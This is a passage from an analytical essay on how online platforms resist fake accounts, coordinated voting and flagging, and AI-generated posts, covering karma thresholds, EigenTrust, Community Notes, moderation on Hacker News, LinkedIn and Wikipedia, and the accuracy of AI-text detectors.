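The simplest defence is to ignore votes from new accounts until they are, say, 30 days old and have earned 100 karma. Sites also use age and karma as evidence when deciding whether a post is spam. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes an entry from Reddit's internal spam log that a bug exposed in 2021. The system had removed a comment from an account that was 0.06 days old (about an hour and a half), with a karma of −1 and four user reports. The entry also listed the user's email and internet providers, technical details of the browser and connection, and a spam score of 0.73 for the text.

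Aging an account takes a seller almost no work, so a four-year-old account sells for less than a dollar. Earning karma takes more work, but a language model can now do it. The University of Zurich researchers who posted AI comments on r/changemyview started with 34 accounts, and Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The other 13 kept posting for months. If they earned nearly all of the experiment's 10,000 karma, they averaged roughly 770 points each, enough to pass most karma thresholds. Reddit's automatic filters did better than the forum's users, who suspected nothing, but still missed more than a third of the accounts.

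In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts that it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran online influence campaigns. Reddit's normal moderation had removed 145 of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, or about half, before the investigation began.

Another weakness of using karma to defend against fake votes is that karma itself comes from votes. Someone with a hundred accounts can have them upvote each other until they all pass the threshold.

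### Trust passed along a network

One answer is to make an endorsement count for more when it comes from somebody trustworthy. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, does this in four steps. Each user divides one unit of trust among the users they endorse. The system gives everyone a starting score, then recalculates each user's score by adding up the endorsements they received, each weighted by the endorser's own score. It also returns a fixed share of all trust to a few users whom the operators chose in advance. It repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. In symbols:

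new scores = (1 − a) × (endorsements weighted by old scores) + a × (scores of the chosen users)

Here a is the share that goes back to the chosen users. To see what this does to a Sybil attack, suppose that a group of fake accounts endorse only each other, and that real users give the group a small share e of their endorsements by mistake. If T is the group's share of all trust, the scores settle when:

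T = (1 − a) × [T + e(1 − T)], so T = (1 − a)e ÷ [1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)]

With a = 0.15 and e = 1%, the group ends up with 5.4% of all trust. The number of fake accounts doesn't appear in the formula, so the group gets 5.4% whether it has ten accounts or ten thousand. That is a large improvement on giving every account an equal vote. Without the chosen users (a = 0), the group would eventually hold all the trust, because trust would flow in and never out.

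The attacker's best move is to increase e. If real users give the group 5% of their endorsements, its share of trust rises to 22%. Fake accounts can win endorsements by posting helpful answers for a few months, which used to require a person who knew the subject. An attacker can also buy the account of a respected user who has lost interest. The operators have to choose the first trusted users, so they become the authority that Douceur said such systems need. A newcomer whom nobody has endorsed has no influence, however good their judgement.

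### Finding voting rings

Accounts under one person's control tend to vote on the same posts. A site can find them by counting how often each pair of accounts votes together and comparing that number with what chance would produce. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts in a month and two accounts each vote on 50 of them. If they chose posts at random, they would have 50 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.25 posts in common on average. An overlap of 20 would be very suspicious. The site can then look for larger groups in which most pairs overlap like this, and count each group as one voter or investigate it.

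But real people don't choose posts at random. Two gardeners who read only the gardening section, which has 200 posts a month, would have about 12 posts in common even if they had never met. A site therefore has to compare people with others who have similar interests, and it may still flag friends, colleagues and fans of the same author.

Attackers can avoid an obvious pattern by having their accounts also vote on unrelated posts and by using a different mix of accounts each time. Sellers already take some precautions, and according to Novaknown, one delivers 50 upvotes an hour by default so that the rise looks natural. These precautions require more accounts and more work for each bought vote, so ring detection can make an attack more expensive even when it doesn't catch the attacker.

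### Checking that a voter is a person

Most large sites text a code to a phone number when someone signs up. They therefore rely on phone companies to verify identity, a role the companies never agreed to take on. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to anyone who wants to open fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a code was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The worldwide average for LinkedIn was $0.11. Codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. But people can usually register an account in one country and use it in another, so strict rules in Japan do little to protect a site.

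The codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced on 25 March 2026 that accounts showing signs of automated posting would have to confirm that a person was behind them, and that permitted bots would carry a label, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Most users will never see the check. It relies at first on passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit was also considering World ID, which scans people with a device called the Orb, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts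 to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Government ID is a last resort that some countries' laws may require. As of November, Reddit still asked only accounts it already suspected, according to Novaknown.

A Face ID check shows that someone was holding the phone, but not that they have only one account, so one person could presumably pass it fifty times for fifty accounts. Preventing a Sybil attack requires a check that each person can pass only once, which usually means storing something unique about them, such as a document number or a code derived from their body.

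The main objection to identity checks is privacy. People use Reddit under invented names to discuss illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would leave rather than risk exposure. Huffman has promised that Reddit won't learn people's real identities and that the companies doing the checks won't learn their Reddit usernames, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Users still have to trust that Reddit and these companies will keep this promise and that nobody will steal the data. Ohanian wrote that he did not know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors or even lurkers", as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). LinkedIn, which is strengthening its verification of profiles and company pages, has an easier task because its members are already supposed to use their real names.

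Even a perfect check would only establish that each voter is a separate person. It wouldn't stop buyers from paying 440 freelancers to vote or affect what people post. Huffman has said Reddit has no plans to crack down on AI-written posts from real people, which he finds annoying but expects to become normal. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check because a researcher ran each one. A limit of one account per person would have hindered the team more, since it ran 34 accounts and presumably had far fewer members.

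### Counting agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers add short corrections to misleading posts, tries to make coordinated votes less useful. A volunteer writes a note, others rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X shows the note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model behind it:

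predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the average rating of all notes by all raters. The rater term i_u is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that often resembles left and right in politics, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note term i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. No one labels raters or notes by side. The system estimates all the values together by choosing those that best predict the actual ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. A note normally needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, add that its f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

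A simple example shows why support from one side isn't enough. Suppose there are two camps, with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1, μ is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. Without the penalty, the note term is the average of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.3.

| Note | Camp A (900 raters) | Camp B | Found it helpful overall | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% helpful | 0% of 100 raters | 90% | 0.20 | No |
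| Bridging | 80% helpful | 80% of 100 raters | 80% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Partisan, with 100 fake raters in camp B | 100% helpful | 50% of 200 raters | 91% | 0.45 | Yes |

An ordinary vote would rank the partisan note above the bridging one. Under bridging, the partisan note fails, and another thousand supporters from camp A wouldn't change that, because the model already attributes their approval to their viewpoint. This makes bridging resistant to ordinary brigades. But if fake accounts first build a rating history that makes them look like members of camp B, their approval looks like agreement between opponents. In the third row, 67 such accounts would be enough for the partisan note to pass.

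Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked on Community Notes, tested this on X's published data. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 existing notes spread themselves across most of the range of viewpoints. The researchers also found that, among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten well-placed ratings could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raised a note's score. The test covered only the core model. X also looks for groups of raters who act together, holds some notes back while more ratings come in, and has added further defences in response to the study.

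Suppressing a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. Even without coordination, no helpful notes appeared when about 12% of raters consistently rated down any note they thought helpful. The algorithm ignores raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but the bad raters were numerous enough to influence that outcome. Twelve per cent of all raters on X would be many accounts, so the threat is more realistic for smaller sites or for topics that few people rate.

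Slowness is a more everyday problem. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes written on X up to January 2025 reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours. Indicator reported in September 2026 that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) describes a second scoring model, added by X in late 2025, that can publish notes with fewer ratings. This should shorten the delay, but it may also reduce the number of fake ratings an attacker needs.

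X has let AI programs propose notes since July 2025, although only people rate them. The scoring model uses only these ratings, so an AI-written note is scored like any other, by whether readers on both sides find it helpful. But there are too few raters. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 88% of notes were still waiting for a verdict, at a time when people wrote nearly all of them. Programs can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, and readers on both sides could still rate a confident note with a subtle mistake as helpful.

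Bridging works best on disputed claims, where people's loyalties distort their ratings in a way the model can predict and subtract. Most AI slop doesn't divide raters this way. A padded article about houseplants has a viewpoint factor close to zero, so the product f_u × f_n nearly vanishes and the score is roughly an average rating adjusted for how generous the raters are. An attacker can then manipulate the score with any group of accounts that have ordinary rating histories, without having to imitate two camps. Volunteers also rate notes on political posts partly because they care who wins the argument, and few of them would spend much time rating articles about houseplants.

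## Flags and reports

Few people would spend an evening rating articles, but a reader who finds one useless can report it in a second. A report, or flag, asks the site to hide, remove or review a post. Someone who downvotes a post is giving an opinion, which others can reasonably not share, while someone who flags it alleges that it breaks a rule and can be mistaken. Sites can reasonably act on fewer flags than downvotes, because a post that breaks the rules shouldn't be there however many people like it.

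Users often blur flagging with downvoting, and a site's design can encourage this. According to its FAQ, Hacker News lets users with enough karma downvote comments but not stories. Someone who thinks a story is rubbish can ignore it, hide it from their own view or flag it, and only flagging affects what other people see.

### From a report to a decision

Many sites first check who is flagging. Hacker News, for example, requires about 30 karma, which keeps out new accounts. Sites then add up the flags, perhaps giving some users' flags more weight. When the total passes a threshold, software hides the post or a moderator reviews it. If the site allows appeals, the author or other users can ask it to restore the post.

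On the discussion site MetaFilter, people decide what to do about flagged content. All flags go into one queue, and moderators look at every flagged item, according to the site's *3 FAQ tagged with flags*. This works only if there are enough moderators to keep up with the flags. Larger sites need software to act on most reports.

A fixed flag threshold is more likely to hide popular posts by mistake. Suppose a site hides any post with five flags, and one reader in 2,000 flags a good post by mistake. If 1,000 people read the post, the chance of five mistaken flags is about 1 in 6,000. If 10,000 people read it, the chance is 56%. Dividing flags by views removes this bias but creates one against new posts, because two flags from the first 40 readers already make a rate of 5%. The Wilson formula, which sites use to rank items with few ratings, would help because a high rate among only 40 readers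 counts as weak evidence under it.

### Hacker News

Daniel Gackle, who moderates Hacker News as dang, explained about nine years ago that flags there first make a story more likely to fall in the ranking and, if there are enough of them, cause the software to "kill" it. A killed story is closed to new comments and hidden from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts.

Users can also bring a dead post back by vouching for it. Y Combinator, the investment firm that owns the site, introduced vouching because banned accounts sometimes post good comments, software filters make mistakes and people flag unfairly. Vouching requires the same small amount of karma as flagging, and a post returns once enough people vouch for it. Moderators review vouched posts and stop people who misuse vouching from using it. They do the same with flagging, according to Y Combinator's *An Update on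 Hacker News*.

The site never allowed generated comments, but in 2025 dang was reluctant to put this in the written guidelines, partly because users were handling the problem well without a rule. He changed his mind in March 2026. A thread by usefulposter took its title from the new rule, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, and had 4,102 points and 1,582 comments about a day later.

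The more surprising half of the rule is the ban on AI-edited comments, which dang said he included to protect people who use ChatGPT to fix their grammar, perhaps because they worry about their English, and then get abuse for sounding like a machine. He added that moderators need to apply the rule with care. One user objected that nobody notices when a model has only corrected a few slips, so the visibly artificial comments may be a small minority of AI-edited comments. That seems right, and it means the rule mostly affects people whose editing is noticeable.

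Moderators can't be certain about those cases either. When a user complained about the site's treatment of their comments, dang replied that it's "impossible to know for sure" whether a model wrote something. He said the site had to use imperfect measures anyway, because it was getting inundated and its users felt strongly. In most similar cases he had traced, the person was using a grammar checker or another tool they didn't think of as AI editing.

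The rule covers comments but not linked articles. In *Ask HN* in July 2026, levkk proposed a flag that would mark an article as AI-generated without lowering its rank, so that readers who dislike such writing could skip it. dang replied that this would be a form of tagging, which the site had always resisted, though he didn't rule it out. He planned instead to ask people why they were flagging a post, with "because I think it's genai" among the choices, along with spam, off-topic and mean.

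Another user asked whether this would make AI-generated articles an offence. dang admitted that his comments implied it, but said he didn't know yet. The site had apparently not added the question by early December. Until it does, a flag on an AI-written article could mean that it is spam, that it is dull or only that a model wrote it, and neither the moderators nor the author can tell which.

### LinkedIn

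LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post on 30 July 2026. Srinivasan, its chief product officer, said slop is hard to define and that the reports would help the company tune its models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Each report therefore also serves as a training example for LinkedIn's quality classifier.

404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* remarks on the wording, since LinkedIn could have asked whether a post seemed AI-generated. LinkedIn defines slop as polished content without substance, according to Social Media Today. But TechSpot reports that the notice sent to authors says some people thought their post seemed AI-generated. The notice doesn't tell authors whether readers found the post empty, and the easiest response is to make it sound less like AI. O'Sullivan (2026), in *What happens if your LinkedIn post gets tagged as AI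 slop*, advises people to avoid stock openers, neat bullet points and em dashes, but a post can follow all of that advice and still lack substance.

It isn't clear what a single report does to a post. Social Media Today says it mainly changes the reporter's own feed and doesn't affect the post's overall performance unless many people report it. O'Sullivan cites a LinkedIn spokesperson who said reported posts lose reach, much as they do when someone answers "not interested". Both could be true if the effect grows with the number of reports, but LinkedIn hasn't published a threshold. Srinivasan has said only that the company combines many signals and has safeguards against people using reports to target others.

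Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that more than a million people clicked the button in its first two weeks. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* instead reports a million uses. Either way, fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users clicked it, and people who bother to report slop may well have stricter tastes than the rest.

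Srinivasan also announced that members were seeing 40% fewer views of "what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks earlier. Engadget suggests that the button is having some effect. The button may have contributed, but LinkedIn changed its detection systems in the same weeks, and TechSpot reports that the company credits both the button and those changes. LinkedIn had also just withdrawn a tool that rewrote people's posts with AI, which could have reduced the supply of such content.

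More importantly, the figure can't show how often LinkedIn is wrong. Suppose the posts it classes as slop used to get 1,000 views, 950 for real slop and 50 for misclassified good posts. If LinkedIn cuts views of all these posts by 40%, they fall to 570 and 30. If the classifier were much worse and the original split were 700 and 300, they would fall to 420 and 180, and the total drop would still be 40%. The figure also leaves out slop that the classifier misses. To estimate the error rate, LinkedIn would have to show readers a random sample of posts it classed as slop and posts it didn't, without labeling them, and publish how often the readers agreed with the classifier. Even then, the result would depend on the readers, since professional editors barely agree on which texts are slop.

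### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors usually discuss a questionable article for at least a week before an administrator deletes it. In obvious cases, an administrator can delete a page without discussion if it meets one of the criteria for speedy deletion. In August 2025 the English-language edition added criterion G15, for pages that a language model generated and no human reviewed.

G15 is deliberately narrow. An editor who nominates a page has to point to at least one of a few definite signs. The page may contain text that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as an offer to expand the article or a remark about its knowledge cutoff. It may cite nonexistent sources that no careful person would cite by mistake. Or its citations may make no sense, as when an article on computing cites a paper about beetles. Editors also keep a longer list of stylistic signs of AI writing, but those signs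 alone aren't enough for speedy deletion.

These tests work better than a reader's impression of the style because anyone can check them. Two administrators who look up the same missing book will reach the same answer. The tests also show that whoever posted the page didn't read it properly, which is more useful to know than whether AI wrote it. But they have a high false negative rate. A person who deletes the chatbot's closing remark and checks that the references exist can keep the rest of the text, whether or not it is accurate. Models that look up their sources also invent fewer of them, so G15 will probably catch a shrinking share of AI-written articles.

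In March 2026 the English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing or to help with a translation, if they check the result. Hacker News, by contrast, forbids AI editing even of one's own comment. The rules differ because people come to Hacker News to talk to each other, while a Wikipedia article has no single author for readers to get to know and isn't harmed by minor corrections.

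The newer rule is much broader than G15 and therefore harder to enforce. Some people naturally write like a language model, so under Wikipedia's policy editors need more than stylistic evidence before they punish anyone. They are also supposed to consider whether the text meets the encyclopaedia's ordinary standards and what else the person has contributed.

### How well people recognise AI text

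Flags on Hacker News and LinkedIn both rely on readers' impressions, so their value depends on how accurate those impressions are. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read professional, dating and hospitality profiles. The participants couldn't tell which profiles a model had written. They relied on misleading cues, such as taking contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. The models predated ChatGPT, and readers have had a lot of practice since then.

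Practice with chatbots makes people much better at recognizing AI-generated text, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers paid people to read 300 non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain why. People who seldom used chatbots did about as well as chance. The majority verdict of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text by paraphrasing or humanizing it. The five noticed words that models use often, but also qualities such as formality and a lack of originality.

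The result shows that skilled readers exist, but it doesn't show that people who flag posts are among them. The five were paid to read whole articles and had to justify every answer, while a typical flagger skims a post of a few sentences and gives no justification.

The table shows how much this matters by comparing two imaginary readers. The first flags 55% of AI-generated posts and 50% of human ones, which is close to guessing. The second flags 90% of AI-generated posts and 5% of human ones. The table gives the share of each reader's flags that are correct, using the same base rates as the earlier detector example.

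| Base rate of AI posts | Reader who nearly guesses | Practised reader |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 44% | 93% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% |

The first reader's flags are almost worthless everywhere, because they are correct hardly more often than flags on random posts. The reliability of the second reader's flags depends on the base rate, as a detector's does. Flags on the same post from several practised readers are much stronger evidence if the readers judged it independently, but readers who have all learned to distrust the same phrase aren't independent.

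Moderators have more experience than most readers, but they also struggle to recognize AI text. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 Reddit moderators for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*. Without a reliable tool, the moderators relied on rules of thumb that were slow and often inaccurate. Explaining the forum's expectations helped somewhat, since some people stop posting AI text once they know it's unwelcome, but it doesn't stop people who intend to deceive.

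Users of ordinary sites don't get the feedback that would improve their judgement of what is AI-generated. A user in levkk's thread pointed out that people looking for AI comments never find out about the ones they missed. They rarely find out about false alarms either, because an author's denial proves nothing. So someone can flag posts for years and become very confident without getting any better at it.

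### Flags as dislikes and as weapons

Many flags have nothing to do with the rules. In the same thread, dang told users to flag what breaks the guidelines, not what they dislike. Others complained that users had flagged thoughtful comments until they were hidden, merely for going against the prevailing opinion. One user admitted to flagging bad-faith arguments much less often when they agreed with the conclusion, perhaps because they didn't notice the bad faith.

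When users suspected a campaign against a political story in early 2026, dang checked every account that had flagged it. About half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, seemed to flag for purely political reasons. The rest had also flagged things like self-promotion and celebrity deaths, and he published a long list of examples. He concluded that flags on political stories come from both people who don't want politics on the site and people who dislike the particular story's politics. Accounts that only flag one side usually lose the right to flag.

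The check is more thorough than anything LinkedIn has released, but it covers one story and relies on one moderator's judgment of people's motives. It would also miss a careful partisan who flags some spam every week to look impartial. The coalition can do harm even without abuse, because a small political group needs fewer flags of its own to bury a story that many others would flag anyway.

Organised flagging is cheaper than organised voting where a few flags are enough to hide a post. If the threshold is five, an attacker needs five accounts, and old Reddit accounts sell for about 56 cents each. A company could therefore hide a rival's announcement for less than $3, and the post only has to stay hidden until the announcement is no longer news. O'Sullivan reports that Waldemar Ingdahl of the Institute for Futures Studies told LinkedIn's Srinivasan that reports have to reflect quality rather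 than disagreement or coordination, and that this is as much a governance problem as a technical one. An "AI slop" button is particularly easy to abuse because the accuser only has to say that a post seems like slop, without identifying a false statement or a broken rule.

### People accused of using AI

In the thread about flagging AI articles, one user wrote a considered reply to another, then added that they had wasted their time on "a clearly ai-written comment". The other user denied that AI had written it, and users flagged one of the accused user's later comments. Readers can't tell from the exchange who was right, and the pair's discussion of whether an author's understanding matters ended there.

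Accusations of using AI do more damage than an ordinary downvote because they concern the person's honesty. On AskHistorians, they often fall on people learning English. On Hacker News, these people may be criticized for their English, but if they correct it with a grammar checker, they may be criticized for using AI because the checker leaves traces of a model.

People wrongly accused of using AI also have trouble clearing their name. They can offer earlier drafts, or writing from before 2022 in the same style, but few people keep drafts of a forum comment. An accusation of copying is easier to answer, because the accused can point to the dates of the two texts. Wikipedia's G15 deletion rule avoids most of this trouble because the evidence is on the page. An editor accused of making up a book citation, for example, can show that the book exists.

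### Weights, reasons and appeals

A site can make flags more reliable by giving more weight to people whose past flags were accurate. If flaggers make their mistakes independently, the right weight for a person's flag is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of bad posts they flag to the share of good posts they flag. This is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9, for the practised reader in the table, and ln(0.55 ÷ 0.50), or about 0.1, for the reader who does little better than guessing. One flag from the first therefore counts as much as about 30 from the second. Hacker News uses a cruder version, in which a person's flags count until the moderators take the privilege away.

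Weighting users by their past flags requires knowing which of those flags were correct. A moderator can usually tell with spam, but often has no way to find out with AI text. The site then ends up measuring how often a user agrees with the moderators, and gives a high weight to users who share the moderators' mistaken suspicions. One Hacker News user who had lost the right to vouch complained in the thread that keeping it meant doing "as dang himself would do". dang, a moderator, replied that people who judge by the guidelines should mostly reach similar judgments to the moderators, and that even he and his colleague disagree on individual cases.

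Weighting has two further weaknesses. Most people flag too rarely to build a record. For example, a user whose only three flags were all correct has a Wilson lower bound of 0.44, which is too low to show skill. An attacker can also earn a high weight by flagging obvious spam for months, then use it against a rival.

A bare flag also mixes up complaints about origin and quality, and asking for a reason helps separate them. *Proposal* (2026) reported that users who objected to AI-written posts on Lobsters, a programmers' site similar to Hacker News, were flagging them as spam, and suggested a separate "AI generated" reason. A user of the question-and-answer network Codidact made the same request in *Add new global flag reason*, and the site now has such a flag. With separate reasons, moderators can delete an advertisement at once, take longer over a suspected chatbot answer, and check how often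 each kind of flag is right.

People flagging a post may still choose whichever reason gets it removed fastest. MetaFilter tells its members not to worry about which reason they pick, because every flag goes into the same queue and a moderator will look at it. An "AI-generated" option also asks readers to judge whether AI wrote the post, which most of them do badly. A site that wants to know about quality would do better to ask whether the post is empty or wrong and, where possible, which sentence is at fault. Fewer people would answer, but a moderator could check what they wrote.

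Appeals can correct individual mistakes if the author knows there is something to appeal. LinkedIn's notices help, although Engadget reports that they appear in the post analytics section, where an occasional user may never look. On Hacker News, the author can email the moderators, and one user in the thread said the moderators had restored comments on request, including some the user thoroughly disagreed with. Vouching makes less work for moderators, but it depends on the minority of users who have turned on the display of dead posts, since nobody else can see them.

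## Detectors of AI-generated text

Most readers are bad at recognising AI-generated text, and no site can pay experienced readers to check everything, so many sites use detectors. A detector gives each text a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text, so a claim that a detector "catches 99%" of AI text means little without the false positive rate, the share of human texts it flags.

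Most detectors are either statistical detectors, which measure how well a language model can predict a text, or trained classifiers, which learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples.

### Statistical detectors

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually from among the likelier ones. A statistical detector runs a model over a finished text instead. At each position it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it averages the results:

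log perplexity = −(1/L) × sum of log(probability of each token)

Here L is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The log perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, the perplexity would be 13.5. People's word choices are generally harder to predict than a model's, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text.

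Perplexity alone is unreliable because it also depends on the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the combination of capybaras and astrophysics is very hard to predict, so the passage gets a high perplexity and looks human-written.

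Their own detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second language model. It calculates how unpredictable the text should be at each point, given what came before, and compares the author's actual choices with that:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × sum over all positions of [sum over all possible tokens of p₁ × log p₂]

Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Suppose both models give one possible next token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. If a token's score is the negative natural log of its probability, the expected score is 1.04. An author who picks the likeliest token scores 0.69, which is 0.67 times the expected score, and one who picks either of the others scores 1.39, or 1.33 times. Over a whole text, human writing averages a ratio of about 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as AI-generated. The capybara passage, which GPT-4 wrote,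 had a ratio of 0.73.

In tests by Hans and colleagues, Binoculars detected over 90% of the output of ChatGPT and other models of the time with a false positive rate of 0.01%, although it had not been trained on ChatGPT's output. But a low score only means that a language model could easily have produced the text. The US Constitution has a low score of 0.76 because it appears so often in training data that models have practically memorised it. Binoculars misclassified three of the 11 famous texts the researchers tried. A forum post that consists mostly of a well-known quotation could be misclassified for the same reason.

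### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a neural network that has learned from texts labelled as human or AI. The obvious way to get the AI texts is to ask a chatbot for them, but they may then differ from the human texts in topic or length. If the human texts are mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts are mostly essays, the network learns to tell reviews from essays.

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how Pangram avoids this. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document in the training set, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text of the same kind on the same topic and of about the same length. For a two-star review of a café, for instance, they would ask the model for a two-star review of that café with the same number of words. They also removed giveaways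 such as an opening "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the network would have learned to look only for those.

Adding more random pairs stopped helping after about 40,000 examples of each type of text, because most pairs were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the half-trained classifier over the rest of their human documents and collected the ones it wrongly classed as AI. They added these to the training set, each with a new mirror, and retrained the network, repeating the cycle for as long as it helped. This method, called hard negative mining, concentrates the training on human writing that resembles a model's, whose authors a site is most likely to accuse by mistake.

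Pangram reported in 2024 that the procedure cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human-written documents kept out of training, and from 6.6% to zero on emails, which the training set didn't include. The company chose the test data itself. Emi and Spero also "strongly discourage" using the classifier as the only evidence in a plagiarism case.

Other companies mix the two approaches or publish less about their methods. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPTZero relies on perplexity and "burstiness" (how much predictability varies across a text), while Originality.ai uses a trained classifier.

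### Independent tests

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested these three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source classifier trained on output from the much older model GPT-2. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, CVs and reviews. Four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, then each wrote 1,992 passages to match the human ones in topic and length.

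Comparing detectors at their default settings can mislead, because one may have a stricter threshold for flagging text than another. Jabarian and Imas therefore set a cap on false positives, adjusted each detector's threshold to stay within it, and measured how much AI text the detector missed. The ranges in the table cover the four AI models.

| Detector | AI text missed, false positives capped at 0.5% | AI text missed, false positives capped at 1% |
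|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, apparently because it gave those passages the same near-certain scores as real AI text. The only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing, so its miss rate at that limit was 100%, which makes it look less accurate than it is. A site that can accept 0.7% would find GPTZero fairly accurate, but couldn't make it more cautious by changing the threshold.

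The test probably overstates the accuracy of all the detectors a little, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. It may overstate Pangram's accuracy in particular, because some of the human passages may have been in Pangram's training data. The passages came from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and old novels, and the training data contained 15 million public reviews and seven million books.

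Epoch AI tested three detectors, using the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. It also had three recent models write 297 passages from plain prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. Pangram made no mistakes. GPTZero flagged no human passages and missed two AI ones. Originality.ai missed one AI passage but wrongly flagged 19 human ones, 16 of them fiction. Plain prompts are the easiest case, and all three detectors missed more AI passages when a model imitated a particular author.

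A perfect score on 495 passages in Epoch AI's test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on that many passages. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish a detector that wrongly flags one writer in 200 from one that wrongly flags one in 10,000, a difference that would affect many writers on a large site.

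*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a larger sample, although one of its authors works for Pangram. Pangram's latest version wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, which by the same reasoning puts its true false-positive rate on such texts below about 0.03%. It detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts.

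More surprisingly, general-purpose chatbots now do just as well. Desai and colleagues gave each model a single text, with no examples or special training, and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. In 2024, GPT-4o was right about the prose only 55% of the time on a smaller sample. Chatbots can also be much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, against $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

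A chatbot can also point to the passages that suggest AI, which gives a moderator something to check, but its reasons aren't always good. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes treated the mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. When it used this reasoning on human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

Forums whose members use pseudonyms have another reason to hesitate about using detectors, because a language model can sometimes identify an account from its writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct account 69% of the time when given one comment by a very active Reddit user.

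### Short posts

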